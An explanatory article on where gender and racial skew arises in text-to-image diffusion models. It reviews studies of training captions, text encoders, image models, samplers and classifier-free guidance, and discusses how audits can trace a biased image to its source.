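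They also used the training captions as prompts. Amplification fell to 0.68 points, and to 2.05 points for captions without gender words. This test is easy for the generator because a caption can reveal a person's gender without stating it, for example by mentioning a beard.

Most, but not all, of the apparent amplification therefore came from an unfair comparison. Even with the best-matched captions, the amplification for the portrait prompt was too large to be due to chance. These findings don't change the results for someone who types "an engineer" and gets men 90% of the time, but they do change the likely explanation. The likely cause is now that captions tend to mention gender when it is unusual, rather than that the image model exaggerates its data.

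### Image models without text

*LightFair*'s comparison of text and image vectors couldn't isolate what the image model adds. A cleaner approach is to remove the text altogether.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, trained diffusion models on photographs of celebrities and of clothes, without captions or guidance. They used the same classifier to label 10,000 generated pictures and a set of real ones, then measured how much the share of pictures with each attribute differed between the two sets. For clear-cut attributes, such as being male or wearing glasses, the average difference was only 0.71 percentage points for the celebrities and 0.98 for the clothes.

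For attributes that come in degrees, such as "young" or "smiling", the average shifts were 3.25 and 4.73 points. Many faces are close to the classifier's borderline for "young", so a slight change in how old people look changes the label of many of them. Very few faces are close to the borderline for "wears glasses". The larger shifts may therefore come more from the classifier than from the generator.

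A smaller diffusion model shifted the shares more than a large one did. This supports the suspicion that the small model Kuchlous and colleagues trained on balanced pictures exaggerated the skew. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results may not extend beyond these two datasets, but the results do make it less likely that diffusion models inherently amplify gender skew strongly.

### Gender features inside the image model

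An image model can certainly store a skew without any text. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied P2, a face generator with no text input, which draws about three men for every seven women. Their method, DiffLens, finds the internal features that control gender and changes them:

1. It records the activations h, a list of numbers, at the narrowest layer in the middle of the image model.
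2. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained for this purpose, rewrites h as a much longer list of features s, in which only a few entries are not zero. Ideally each feature stands for one thing, such as short hair, whereas a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.
3. A classifier predicts gender from s, and DiffLens calculates how much each feature contributes to the prediction across 1,000 generated pictures.
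4. During generation, DiffLens multiplies the most influential features by a constant or adds a constant to them, converts s back into h, and lets the image model continue.

The features it found included short hair, a moustache and a face turned to the side. Changing the selected features gave P2 an almost exactly equal split of men and women, and a stronger change reversed the original ratio to seven men for every three women.

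Shi and colleagues also tried changing the most active neurons, or the most active features, instead of those DiffLens selects. Changing the neurons lowered the more common gender's share only from about 66% to 63%, and changing the features raised it to about 71%. Disturbing the layer is therefore not enough to balance the pictures, and it matters which features are changed.

In Stable Diffusion, the same method reduced the more common gender's average share across four occupations from about 90% to 53%. It reduced racial skew much less, from a score of 0.558 to 0.401.

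P2 has no text encoder, so its skew must come from its training pictures or from how the image model learned them. In Stable Diffusion, the gender features may only pass on a skew already in the vector for "nurse". Changing those features would balance the pictures whether the skew began in the text vector or in the image model. Both image models are U-Nets, so the experiment doesn't show whether newer image models have features that are as easy to adjust.

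### The sampler

The image model only estimates noise. A separate procedure, the sampler, sets the number of steps, the amount of noise removed at each one and whether fresh noise is added. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, kept the trained models fixed and changed only these settings.

In one test of Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the number of steps increased from 6 to 250. The share of women fell from 5.1% to 1.3%, about a quarter of its earlier level. The skew kept growing after picture quality had stopped improving. Each setting had at least 650 usable pictures, so chance can't easily explain the difference.

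Roos and colleagues suggest that taking few steps causes numerical errors early on, which push some pictures away from the most typical result. Later steps repair the picture without undoing this change. If so, the higher figure is closer to what the model learned, and the errors make it look less skewed than it is.

In a test on handwritten digits whose background colour usually matched the digit, the effect of fresh noise depended on when it was added. Noise added near the start or end of generation made almost no difference to the colours, but noise added in between strengthened the usual match. This suggests that the colour is determined in the middle of the process. A person's gender may be determined at a different stage, since photographs of people are far more complex than digits on coloured backgrounds.

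### Separating guidance from everything else

Classifier-free guidance exaggerates the difference that the prompt makes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, separate its effect on skew from all the others. Let Q_s(a) be group a's share of the pictures at guidance scale s, and let T(a) be the reference share. Then

Q_s(a) − T(a) = [ Q_s(a) − Q_r(a) ] + [ Q_r(a) − T(a) ]

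The left side is the total bias. The first bracket is the guidance bias, and the second is the model bias. For an ordinary generator, the scale r is 1, which turns guidance off.

Suppose 70% of the nurses a generator draws are women without guidance, and 87% are women at a guidance scale of 7. If the benchmark is equal shares of women and men, the total bias is 37 points, with 20 from the model and 17 from guidance. If the benchmark is the American workforce, in which about 87% of nurses are women, the total bias is about zero, because a model bias of about −17 points cancels the guidance bias of 17.

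"Model bias" here covers the training data, the text encoder and the image model, so this formula can't separate their effects.

### Why guidance multiplies group differences

Let f(x) measure how well a picture x fits the prompt, meaning how much likelier the model considers the picture with the prompt than without it. At a guidance scale of s, guidance aims to multiply each picture's probability by f(x)ˢ⁻¹. Adding up the pictures of two groups, A and B, gives

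Q_s(A) / Q_s(B) = [ Q₁(A) / Q₁(B) ] × [ mean of fˢ⁻¹ over A / mean of fˢ⁻¹ over B ]

If pictures of both groups have the same distribution of f, the last fraction is 1 and guidance doesn't change the shares. Otherwise, the difference between the groups grows with s.

Suppose every picture of a woman fits "a nurse" 1.2 times as well as every picture of a man. At a scale of 4, the ratio of women to men is multiplied by 1.2³ = 1.73, and at a scale of 7 by 1.2⁶ = 2.99. The table shows the share of women for two starting points, and for the opposite case, in which men fit 1.2 times as well:

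| Guidance scale | Women fit better, starting at 50% | Women fit better, starting at 70% | Men fit better, starting at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 4 | 63% | 80% | 57% |
| 7 | 75% | 87% | 44% |
| 10 | 84% | 92% | 31% |

Guidance alone can therefore heavily skew the output of a generator with no model bias. It can also shrink or even reverse a majority, because the direction of the skew depends on which group fits the prompt better, not on which is larger. Real generators follow this formula only roughly.

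Kim and colleagues tested the idea with an older kind of guidance, in which a separate classifier scores how well the partly formed picture meets a condition. For "smiling" faces, the share of women varied by 20.6 points across guidance scales. When they trained the classifier to give men and women the same distribution of scores, the variation fell to 3.5 points. For "blond hair", it fell from 39.2 to 12.4.

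In another test, they used coloured digits in place of occupations and genders. Without guidance, the share of red digits stayed within about 2 points of the training data, and it moved further away as the guidance scale increased. When they guided the same image model with two classifiers that had opposite biases, the colours shifted in opposite directions, so the guidance must have determined the direction.

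### Why FLUX.2 favours male majorities

Kim and colleagues then compared low and high guidance scales in two newer generators, using 25 occupations and four prompts for each. They checked how often stronger guidance enlarged the share of whichever gender is the majority in the American workforce:

| | Male-majority occupations | Female-majority occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3: majority grew | 75.0% of cases | 70.8% of cases |
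| Stable Diffusion 3: average growth in those cases | 8.4 points | 5.2 points |
| FLUX.2: majority grew | 96.2% of cases | 39.6% of cases |
| FLUX.2: average growth in those cases | 18.2 points | 13.1 points |

For FLUX.2, these percentages correspond to 50 of 52 cases and 19 of 48. The four prompts for each occupation aren't independent, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in how often majorities grew in Stable Diffusion 3 could easily be due to chance.

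The explanation that Kim and colleagues offer is, surprisingly, that these generators lean towards *women* when the prompt is empty. Guidance pushes away from the empty-prompt estimate, so it pushes away from women. If all pictures of the same gender fit the prompt equally well, the ratio of f between women and men is

(women-to-men ratio with the prompt) / (women-to-men ratio with the empty prompt)

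If images of one occupation show 70% men without guidance and images of another show 70% women, a guidance scale of 2 raises both majorities to 84% when the empty prompt produces equal numbers of men and women. When the empty prompt produces 63% women, the same scale raises the male majority to 90% but the female majority to only 76%.

The 63% is from FLUX.2. Kim and colleagues plotted the share of women at the high guidance scale against the share at the low scale, and the fitted curve crossed the line of no change at 63%. Stronger guidance tended to raise the share of women in occupations above that point and lower it in occupations below, so an occupation with 55% women at the low scale would tend to have fewer at the high scale. The crossing was at 61% for Stable Diffusion 3 and below 50% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The Stable Diffusion 1.5 result fits its training on LAION data if that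 data also shows more men than women, as LAION-400M does.

To test the explanation, they changed only the empty prompt. They took its vector, E(∅), and moved it towards "male":

E(∅′) = E(∅) + α · [ E(male) − E(female) ] / |E(male) − E(female)|

The crossing moved to 52% in Stable Diffusion 3 and 50% in FLUX.2. The difference in amplification between the two sides of the crossing shrank from 3.8 points to 0.3 in Stable Diffusion 3, and from 8.2 to 4.7 in FLUX.2.

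This is good evidence that the empty prompt affects who appears in the pictures, because the user's prompt and the image model stayed the same. It is weaker evidence that the empty prompt's lean towards women originally caused the imbalance, because subtracting a more male estimate should produce more women whatever the cause, and more than half of the difference in FLUX.2 remained. Counting the men and women in pictures made with an empty prompt would test this more directly. Kim and colleagues suggest the lean might come from developers' attempts to rebalance the training data or objective, but neither generator's data is public.

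The pattern is less regular with more than two groups. When Stable Diffusion 3's pictures were sorted into four racial groups, stronger guidance increased the majority group's share in pictures of authors but reduced it in pictures of singers and scientists.

### How much of the skew is guidance?

In FLUX.2, guidance accounts for less of the skew than all other causes combined. Across 33 occupations, the women's share was an average of 44.3 percentage points from equality at each occupation's most skewed guidance scale. The share varied by an average of 15.9 points between scales of 1 and 5, so on average at least 28 of the 44 points were present at every scale, including 1, where guidance is off.

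Kim and colleagues' method, StayFair, adjusts the empty prompt separately for each occupation until the share of women is about the same at the lowest and highest guidance scales. This reduced the variation in FLUX.2 from 15.9 points to 8.4 and the worst deviation from 44.3 to 36.0, without noticeably reducing picture quality.

Guidance matters more for generators that researchers have already tried to balance. Kim and colleagues tested a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that earlier researchers had fine-tuned to draw equal numbers of men and women at a guidance scale of 7.5. Between scales of 2.5 and 12.5, the share of women still varied by an average of 19.3 percentage points. StayFair reduced that variation to 9.4 points.

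## How can a biased image be traced to its source?

A single picture is weak evidence that an image generator is biased. Given the prompt "a photo of a nurse", a generator that draws women 99% of the time is only about twice as likely to produce a woman as one that draws women half the time. But it is more than 900 times as likely to produce ten women in a row. For much the same reason, *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023), which traces generated pictures back to influential training pictures, considers the whole range of pictures that a generator could still produce at each step, not only the finished one.

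### How many images are enough?

Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, use a formula called the Hoeffding bound to set the margin of error:

margin = √[ ln(2K/α) / 2N ]

N is the number of images at each setting, K is the number of settings, and α is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 100 images at one setting and α = 0.05, the margin is 0.136, or about 14 percentage points. If 80 of the 100 images of nurses show women, the true share could be from about 66% to 94%. The usual normal approximation gives a margin of only 8 points for the same result, but the Hoeffding bound holds for any true share and any number of images.

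Testing five guidance scales at once widens the margin of error to 16 points, because there are more chances for one of the estimates to be off. Narrowing the margin to 5 points at a single scale takes 738 images. These margins don't account for mistakes by the classifier that labels the images. Results for one prompt also reveal little about a differently worded one, no matter how many images are tested.

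The auditor also has to decide in advance how much skew is acceptable. Suppose the limit is 10 points from equal shares. If 80 of 100 nurses are women, the gap is between 16 and 44 points, which exceeds the limit. If 62 are women, the gap is between 0 and 26 points, so the audit is inconclusive.

### Changing one stage at a time

To find the source of a skew, researchers can change one stage, leave the others alone and reuse the random seeds, the numbers that determine the starting noise. Reusing the seeds makes small effects easier to detect. For example, a generator might draw a woman in 85 of 100 pictures, each from a different seed, and in 75 of 100 after a change to the text encoder. With two unrelated sets of seeds, the margin of error on that 10-point drop would be about 11 points, so the drop could be due to chance. With the same seeds, researchers can count how many pictures changed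 in each direction. If 12 went from a woman to a man and only 2 went the other way, chance alone would produce a split at least this lopsided about 1% of the time.

A reasonable order is to start with the tests that need the least access:

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Read the text that reaches the encoder | Whether a rewriter added a gender | What the generator would have drawn from the original prompt |
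| Remove the system prompt | How much the skew depends on that instruction | The source of any skew that remains |
| Measure how far "nurse" leans towards "woman", compared with other occupations | Whether the encoder supplies a gender association | Whether the image model uses it |
| Give the image model different text vectors | Whether the pictures respond to the vectors | Whether the original vectors caused the original skew |
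| Vary the guidance scale | How much skew guidance adds or removes | The source of the skew without guidance |
| Count the people in matching training pictures | Whether the generator departs from its data | Whether the data caused the skew |

Reading the rewritten prompts can answer part of the question. Suppose 95 of 100 pictures show women, and 70 of the 100 rewritten prompts specify a woman. If all 70 produced pictures of women, so did 25 of the 30 prompts that left gender unspecified, or 83%. The rewriter contributed to the bias, but a later stage must have too. Running the original prompt without rewriting it, using the same seeds, would show how much the rewriter added.

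When researchers removed the system prompts from Qwen-Image and SANA, nearly all the skew remained, so the next step would be to examine the text vectors.

### Measuring the lean

*Revealing Gender Bias from Prompt to Image in Stable Diffusion* (2025) compares sets of three prompts that differ only in gender, such as the same caption with "person", "woman" or "man", and uses the same seed within each set. In three versions of Stable Diffusion, the neutral prompt was closer to the masculine one than to the feminine one in the text vectors, in the finished latent and in the picture. The study concludes that the bias starts in the text embedding.

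Although the embedding comes first, finding the same bias at every stage doesn't show that one stage caused it in the next, because the image model could have learned it separately. The comparison also needs a baseline to rule out effects such as word frequency.

Mandal, Leavy and Little (2024), in *Generated Bias*, try to isolate what the diffusion stage adds. They use CLIP to measure the gender association among the texts, TT, and among the generated pictures, II, and calculate

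δ = | |II| − |TT| |

This has two problems. Cosines between pictures and cosines between texts aren't on the same scale, which also undermined *LightFair*'s comparison. The formula also ignores signs, so δ would be 0 if the diffusion stage turned a male lean into an equally strong female one. Their second measure divides the text-to-image association by the text association, and reaches 26 for gymnastics but only about 1.7 for engineers. A ratio that large can simply mean that the text association was close to zero.

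Mandal and colleagues also observe that DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2 differ in bias, though both use CLIP. This is only weak evidence that something besides the encoder contributes to the bias, because the two encoders are not identical. Stable Diffusion 2 uses OpenCLIP, a separately trained version of CLIP.

### Swapping the vectors

Changing the text vectors is a stronger test than measuring them, if there is a control, such as an equally large change in an unrelated direction. *FairImagen* (2025) reduces skew by editing the prompt's vectors without changing the image model, but this moderately reduces picture quality and how well pictures match their prompts. It also adds random noise to the vectors, which reduces the skew further, so such a control is especially important.

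Some generators also have more than one set of text vectors to swap. *Embedding Arithmetic* changes only CLIP's pooled vector in FLUX.1-dev, on the grounds that this vector carries general attributes such as demographics, while T5's vectors carry finer details of language. Any skew that remained after that change could still come from T5's vectors.

*Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) describes causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a change in the input into an indirect effect through a chosen part of the network and a direct effect that bypasses it. This method could separate the effects of FLUX.1's two text encoders, CLIP and T5. A researcher could add the word "male" to the prompt "a nurse" for CLIP but not for T5, then do the reverse. The first combination would show how much of the word's effect CLIP's vector can produce by itself, and the second would show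 the same for T5.

If the skew remains after every change to the text vectors, the next place to look is inside the image model. In *FairFlow*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran two prompts with the same seed, copied the output of one layer from the second run into the first, and measured how similar the first picture became to the second. In FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, a few layers had most of the influence. They conclude that, of these layers, the early ones set up the picture's structure, the middle ones take stereotyped concepts from the text, and the late ones spread those concepts across the picture.

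But the similarity score covers the whole image, so a layer that controls the background could also score highly. And a layer that can turn one nurse into another isn't necessarily the source of the generator's preference for female nurses.

### Auditing the guidance scale

Rahman and colleagues audited Stable Diffusion 1.5 with and without StayFair, the method that adjusts the empty prompt. CLIP scored each picture from 0 (feminine) to 1 (masculine). The table shows the range for the largest gap from 0.5 at any guidance scale, with 0.1 as the limit:

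| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | With StayFair |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0.37–0.47, violation | 0.16–0.26, violation |
| Librarian | 0.41–0.51, violation | 0.34–0.44, violation |
| Scientist | 0.07–0.17, inconclusive | 0.04–0.14, inconclusive |

The researchers made these final estimates without generating pictures. They trained a small network to predict how the CLIP score changes during denoising, which cut the time per sample from 5 seconds to 0.26. The ranges don't include that network's errors. In tests on the unmodified generator, predicted and real scores differed by as much as 0.093, which is almost as large as the limit. The unmodified generator's violations for lawyers and librarians are too large for such errors to explain, but the result for scientists could be on either side of the limit.

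The savings also depend on reusing the network, because training and testing it took 7,600 full runs of the generator per prompt. The width of the ranges implies eight guidance scales, so auditing them directly with 1,000 pictures each would have taken 8,000 runs.

### When the effects don't add up

Even with perfect tests, there may be no single answer to how much of the skew each component caused. Suppose researchers could build a balanced version of the text encoder and a balanced version of the image model, and then measured the share of women among nurses for every combination:

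| | Original image model | Balanced image model |
|---|---|---|
| Original encoder | 90% | 80% |
| Balanced encoder | 75% | 50% |

Changing both the encoder and the image model removes 40 points of skew. If the researchers change the encoder first, the encoder accounts for 15 points and the image model for 25. If they change the image model first, the image model accounts for 10 points and the encoder for 30. The encoder's share of the reduction is therefore 38% or 75%, depending only on the order.

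Part of the disagreement comes from using percentages. Balancing the encoder cuts the ratio of women to men from 9:1 to 3:1 with the original image model, and from 4:1 to 1:1 with the balanced one. These reductions, by factors of three and four, are much closer than the corresponding drops of 15 and 30 percentage points in the share of women.

One way to remove the effect of order is to average over every possible order, which gives each component its Shapley value. Here the encoder's share is 22.5 points and the image model's is 17.5, which add up to 40. These shares are a convention for dividing blame and don't predict the effect of a single fix. Fixing only the encoder still removes 15 points, not 22.5.

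The same method can divide credit among sources of training data. *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* (2024) estimates how much each of 50 celebrities' photographs contributed to the demographic diversity of a face generator's output. It does so by fine-tuning smaller versions of the generator on many combinations of celebrities. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) points out that exact retraining is feasible only with a few contributors, and text-to-image generators rarely have so few. The number of combinations rises from four with two components to about a quadrillion with 50 contributors.

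Testing for an interaction also takes many images. In the example, the separate effects of 15 and 10 points add up to 15 points less than the combined effect. The margin of error on that difference would be about 16 points with 100 independent images per combination, and about 5 points with 1,000.

### CO-ALIGN

There is some evidence that the encoder and the image model interact in this way. Mansi, Kori and Leofante (2026), in *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs*, introduced CO-ALIGN, which retrains both components of Stable Diffusion 1.5. It begins by building a concept graph for each, a table of how similar "nurse", "male nurse" and "female nurse" are to one another:

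- In the text encoder, similarity is the cosine between the average last-layer vectors for two concepts.
- The image model has no single vector for a concept. CO-ALIGN generates a picture of each concept and calculates which cross-attention weights most affect its CLIP score. Two concepts are similar if they depend on the same attention heads.

CO-ALIGN first retrains the encoder to make "nurse" equally similar to "male nurse" and "female nurse". Then it freezes the encoder and retrains the image model towards the same goal.

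Mansi and colleagues tested four occupations with 500 pictures each, and compared CO-ALIGN with methods that edit only one component. DiffLens is the method that adjusts gender features inside the image model. In every score column, lower is better, and the picture quality score is from the gender tests. The shares are converted from the gender scores:

| Method | Component edited | Gender score | Share of the more common gender | Race score | Picture quality (FID) |
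|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.564 | 90% | 0.558 | 120.1 |
| Fine-tuning | Text encoder | 0.050 | 54% | 0.198 | 161.5 |
| DiffLens | Image model | 0.046 | 53% | 0.401 | 112.8 |
| CO-ALIGN | Both | 0.032 | 52% | 0.043 | 98.9 |

The paper describes the gender result as a 30% improvement on the next best method, but the difference is about one percentage point. Editing either component alone nearly balanced men and women. CO-ALIGN's advantage on race was much larger.

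The evidence of an interaction comes mainly from incoherent pictures, meaning those in which a vision-language model couldn't recognize the requested occupation. Two methods that edit only the encoder and two that edit only the image model reduced the gender skew but produced many more incoherent pictures. In a published example, the first stage of CO-ALIGN also produced incoherent pictures. Retraining the image model fixed this, presumably by adapting the model to the altered vectors.

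After both stages, CO-ALIGN produced 88% fewer incoherent pictures than the *original* generator. The extra training must therefore have done more than repair the damage from the first stage, so it is harder to attribute the whole improvement to matching the two components.

The comparison isn't a full two-by-two test either. Most of the single-component results come from other methods, which differ from CO-ALIGN in more than the component they edit. DiffLens, the strongest competing method on gender, isn't among the methods named in the incoherence comparison.

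The concept graphs also have limits. The image model's graph depends on CLIP scores, so CLIP's stereotypes could affect it. Two concepts can also rely on the same attention heads without the image model confusing them. In a separate experiment on blocking nudity, retraining a few concepts also moved related ones that nobody had selected, so an edit to "nurse" might affect related concepts too. Mansi and colleagues tested only Stable Diffusion 1.5, and say that the image model's graph would need to be redesigned for transformers.

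### Attention heads

Some researchers look for bias in much smaller parts of a network. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, studied how CLIP classifies photographs of people in 42 occupations. They ranked its 384 attention heads by how closely each head's output matched CLIP's text vectors for gender and for occupations. They then replaced each selected head's output with its average over all the photographs, so that it was the same for every photograph.

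Replacing four attention heads lowered the association between gender and CLIP's predictions from 0.381 to 0.362, on a scale where 0 means no association. Replacing four random heads from the same layers left it at 0.381. The effect was much larger for photographs of doctors, where the share of women CLIP labelled as nurses fell from 78% to 55%. But accuracy on actual nurses fell by 5.4 points, which offset some of the improvement. The same method failed to find heads responsible for age bias.

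One head reduced the association for doctors by 0.162 on its own, which the paper reports as 87% of the combined reduction of 0.187. But the separate reductions from all four heads add up to 0.246, or 132% of the combined reduction. The heads' effects therefore overlap, and the percentage for any one head depends on which others are still active.

This experiment concerns CLIP's image encoder, but generators such as Stable Diffusion use its text encoder, so these heads can't have caused a skew in Stable Diffusion's pictures. The same procedure might work on the text encoder too.

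### Searching for revealing prompts

An auditor who tries the wrong prompts can miss a generator's bias. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write prompts that don't mention gender. As it writes, classifiers estimate from the image model's internal activations whether each possible wording would produce images of men or women. The search keeps wordings that sound natural and strongly favour the chosen gender.

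In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the language model's ordinary prompts produced men 69% of the time, and a search for prompts that favour men raised this to 91%. A search for prompts that favour women raised their share from 27% to 66%. Adding "with intense focus" to "scientist" raised the share of men from 65% to 95%.

The search also found skew in a version with a text encoder fine-tuned for fairness. That version drew 49% men for a standard list of occupation prompts, but 76% for the search's prompts. An edit that balances "a photo of a nurse" may therefore leave the same associations in place for other wordings.

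These results come from the worst prompts the search could find, so they don't show what typical users see. Some of the prompts also aren't neutral. Plitsis and colleagues removed 17% of the male-biased prompts for the original generator because they revealed a gender, and one of their published examples describes a doctor committed to "her patient's well-being". The search doesn't identify which stage causes the bias, but it provides more prompts for the tests that can.

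### Objects and colours

A skew may also come from a word that has nothing to do with the occupation. In *How Bias Binds*, a 2026 conference paper, Li, Chang and Chen tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 with prompts such as "an assistant wearing a pink hat". Adding a scarf raised the gender skew for assistants from below 0.6 to above 0.9, while adding a briefcase reduced it for secretaries. Such additions did not change the average skew across occupations, which stayed at 0.69.

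The researchers then tried to find which words made the assistant in a pink hat female. They removed the "woman" direction from the vectors of selected tokens, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender direction from word vectors. Changing "assistant", "pink" or "hat" alone made little difference. Changing both tokens of "an assistant", or all three of "a pink hat", produced a man. Changing all five produced a hat with nobody wearing it, probably because the "woman" direction also contains information about being a person.

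These individual pictures are weak evidence about how often each edit works. If several tokens contain the same gender information, a failed edit to "assistant" doesn't rule that word out as a source of the bias.

### What can outsiders learn about a closed system?

Someone who can only submit prompts can still measure how skewed the images are for a given prompt on a given date. If the service returns its revised prompts, they can also check the prompt rewriter for bias.

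Changing the prompt is also an experiment. *BiasConnect* (2025) specifies one attribute in the prompt, such as gender, and measures how the distribution of another, such as age, changes in the pictures. This can show that balancing men and women would make the ages less balanced, but it can't show which stage links the two. It also compares attributes in pairs, so it can miss an effect that passes through a third attribute.

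None of these tests can show whether the bias comes from the text encoder or the image model. A skewed text vector and an image model that follows it closely could produce exactly the same pictures as a neutral vector and a skewed image model. Many services also don't let users fix the seed or guidance scale, and a provider may update the system between rounds of testing.

In the audit that Rahman and colleagues propose, the provider hands over the intermediate states of each image, along with the prompts, guidance scales, seeds, sampler settings and a record of which model produced them. That would be enough to check how the skew changes with guidance. To trace it to a stage, a developer would also have to disclose or provide:

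- the final text that reached the encoder, including any system prompt
- the exact text encoders and the layers that supply their vectors
- a way to submit other text vectors while keeping the image model and seeds fixed
- the vector used for the empty prompt
- counts of the people in training pictures for each occupation, with and without captions that state a gender.

A developer could offer most of this through a restricted testing service without publishing the model's weights. The auditor would still need to choose the prompts and seeds, and regenerate some of the images on the public system. Otherwise, the developer could submit only favourable results, or results from a different model.
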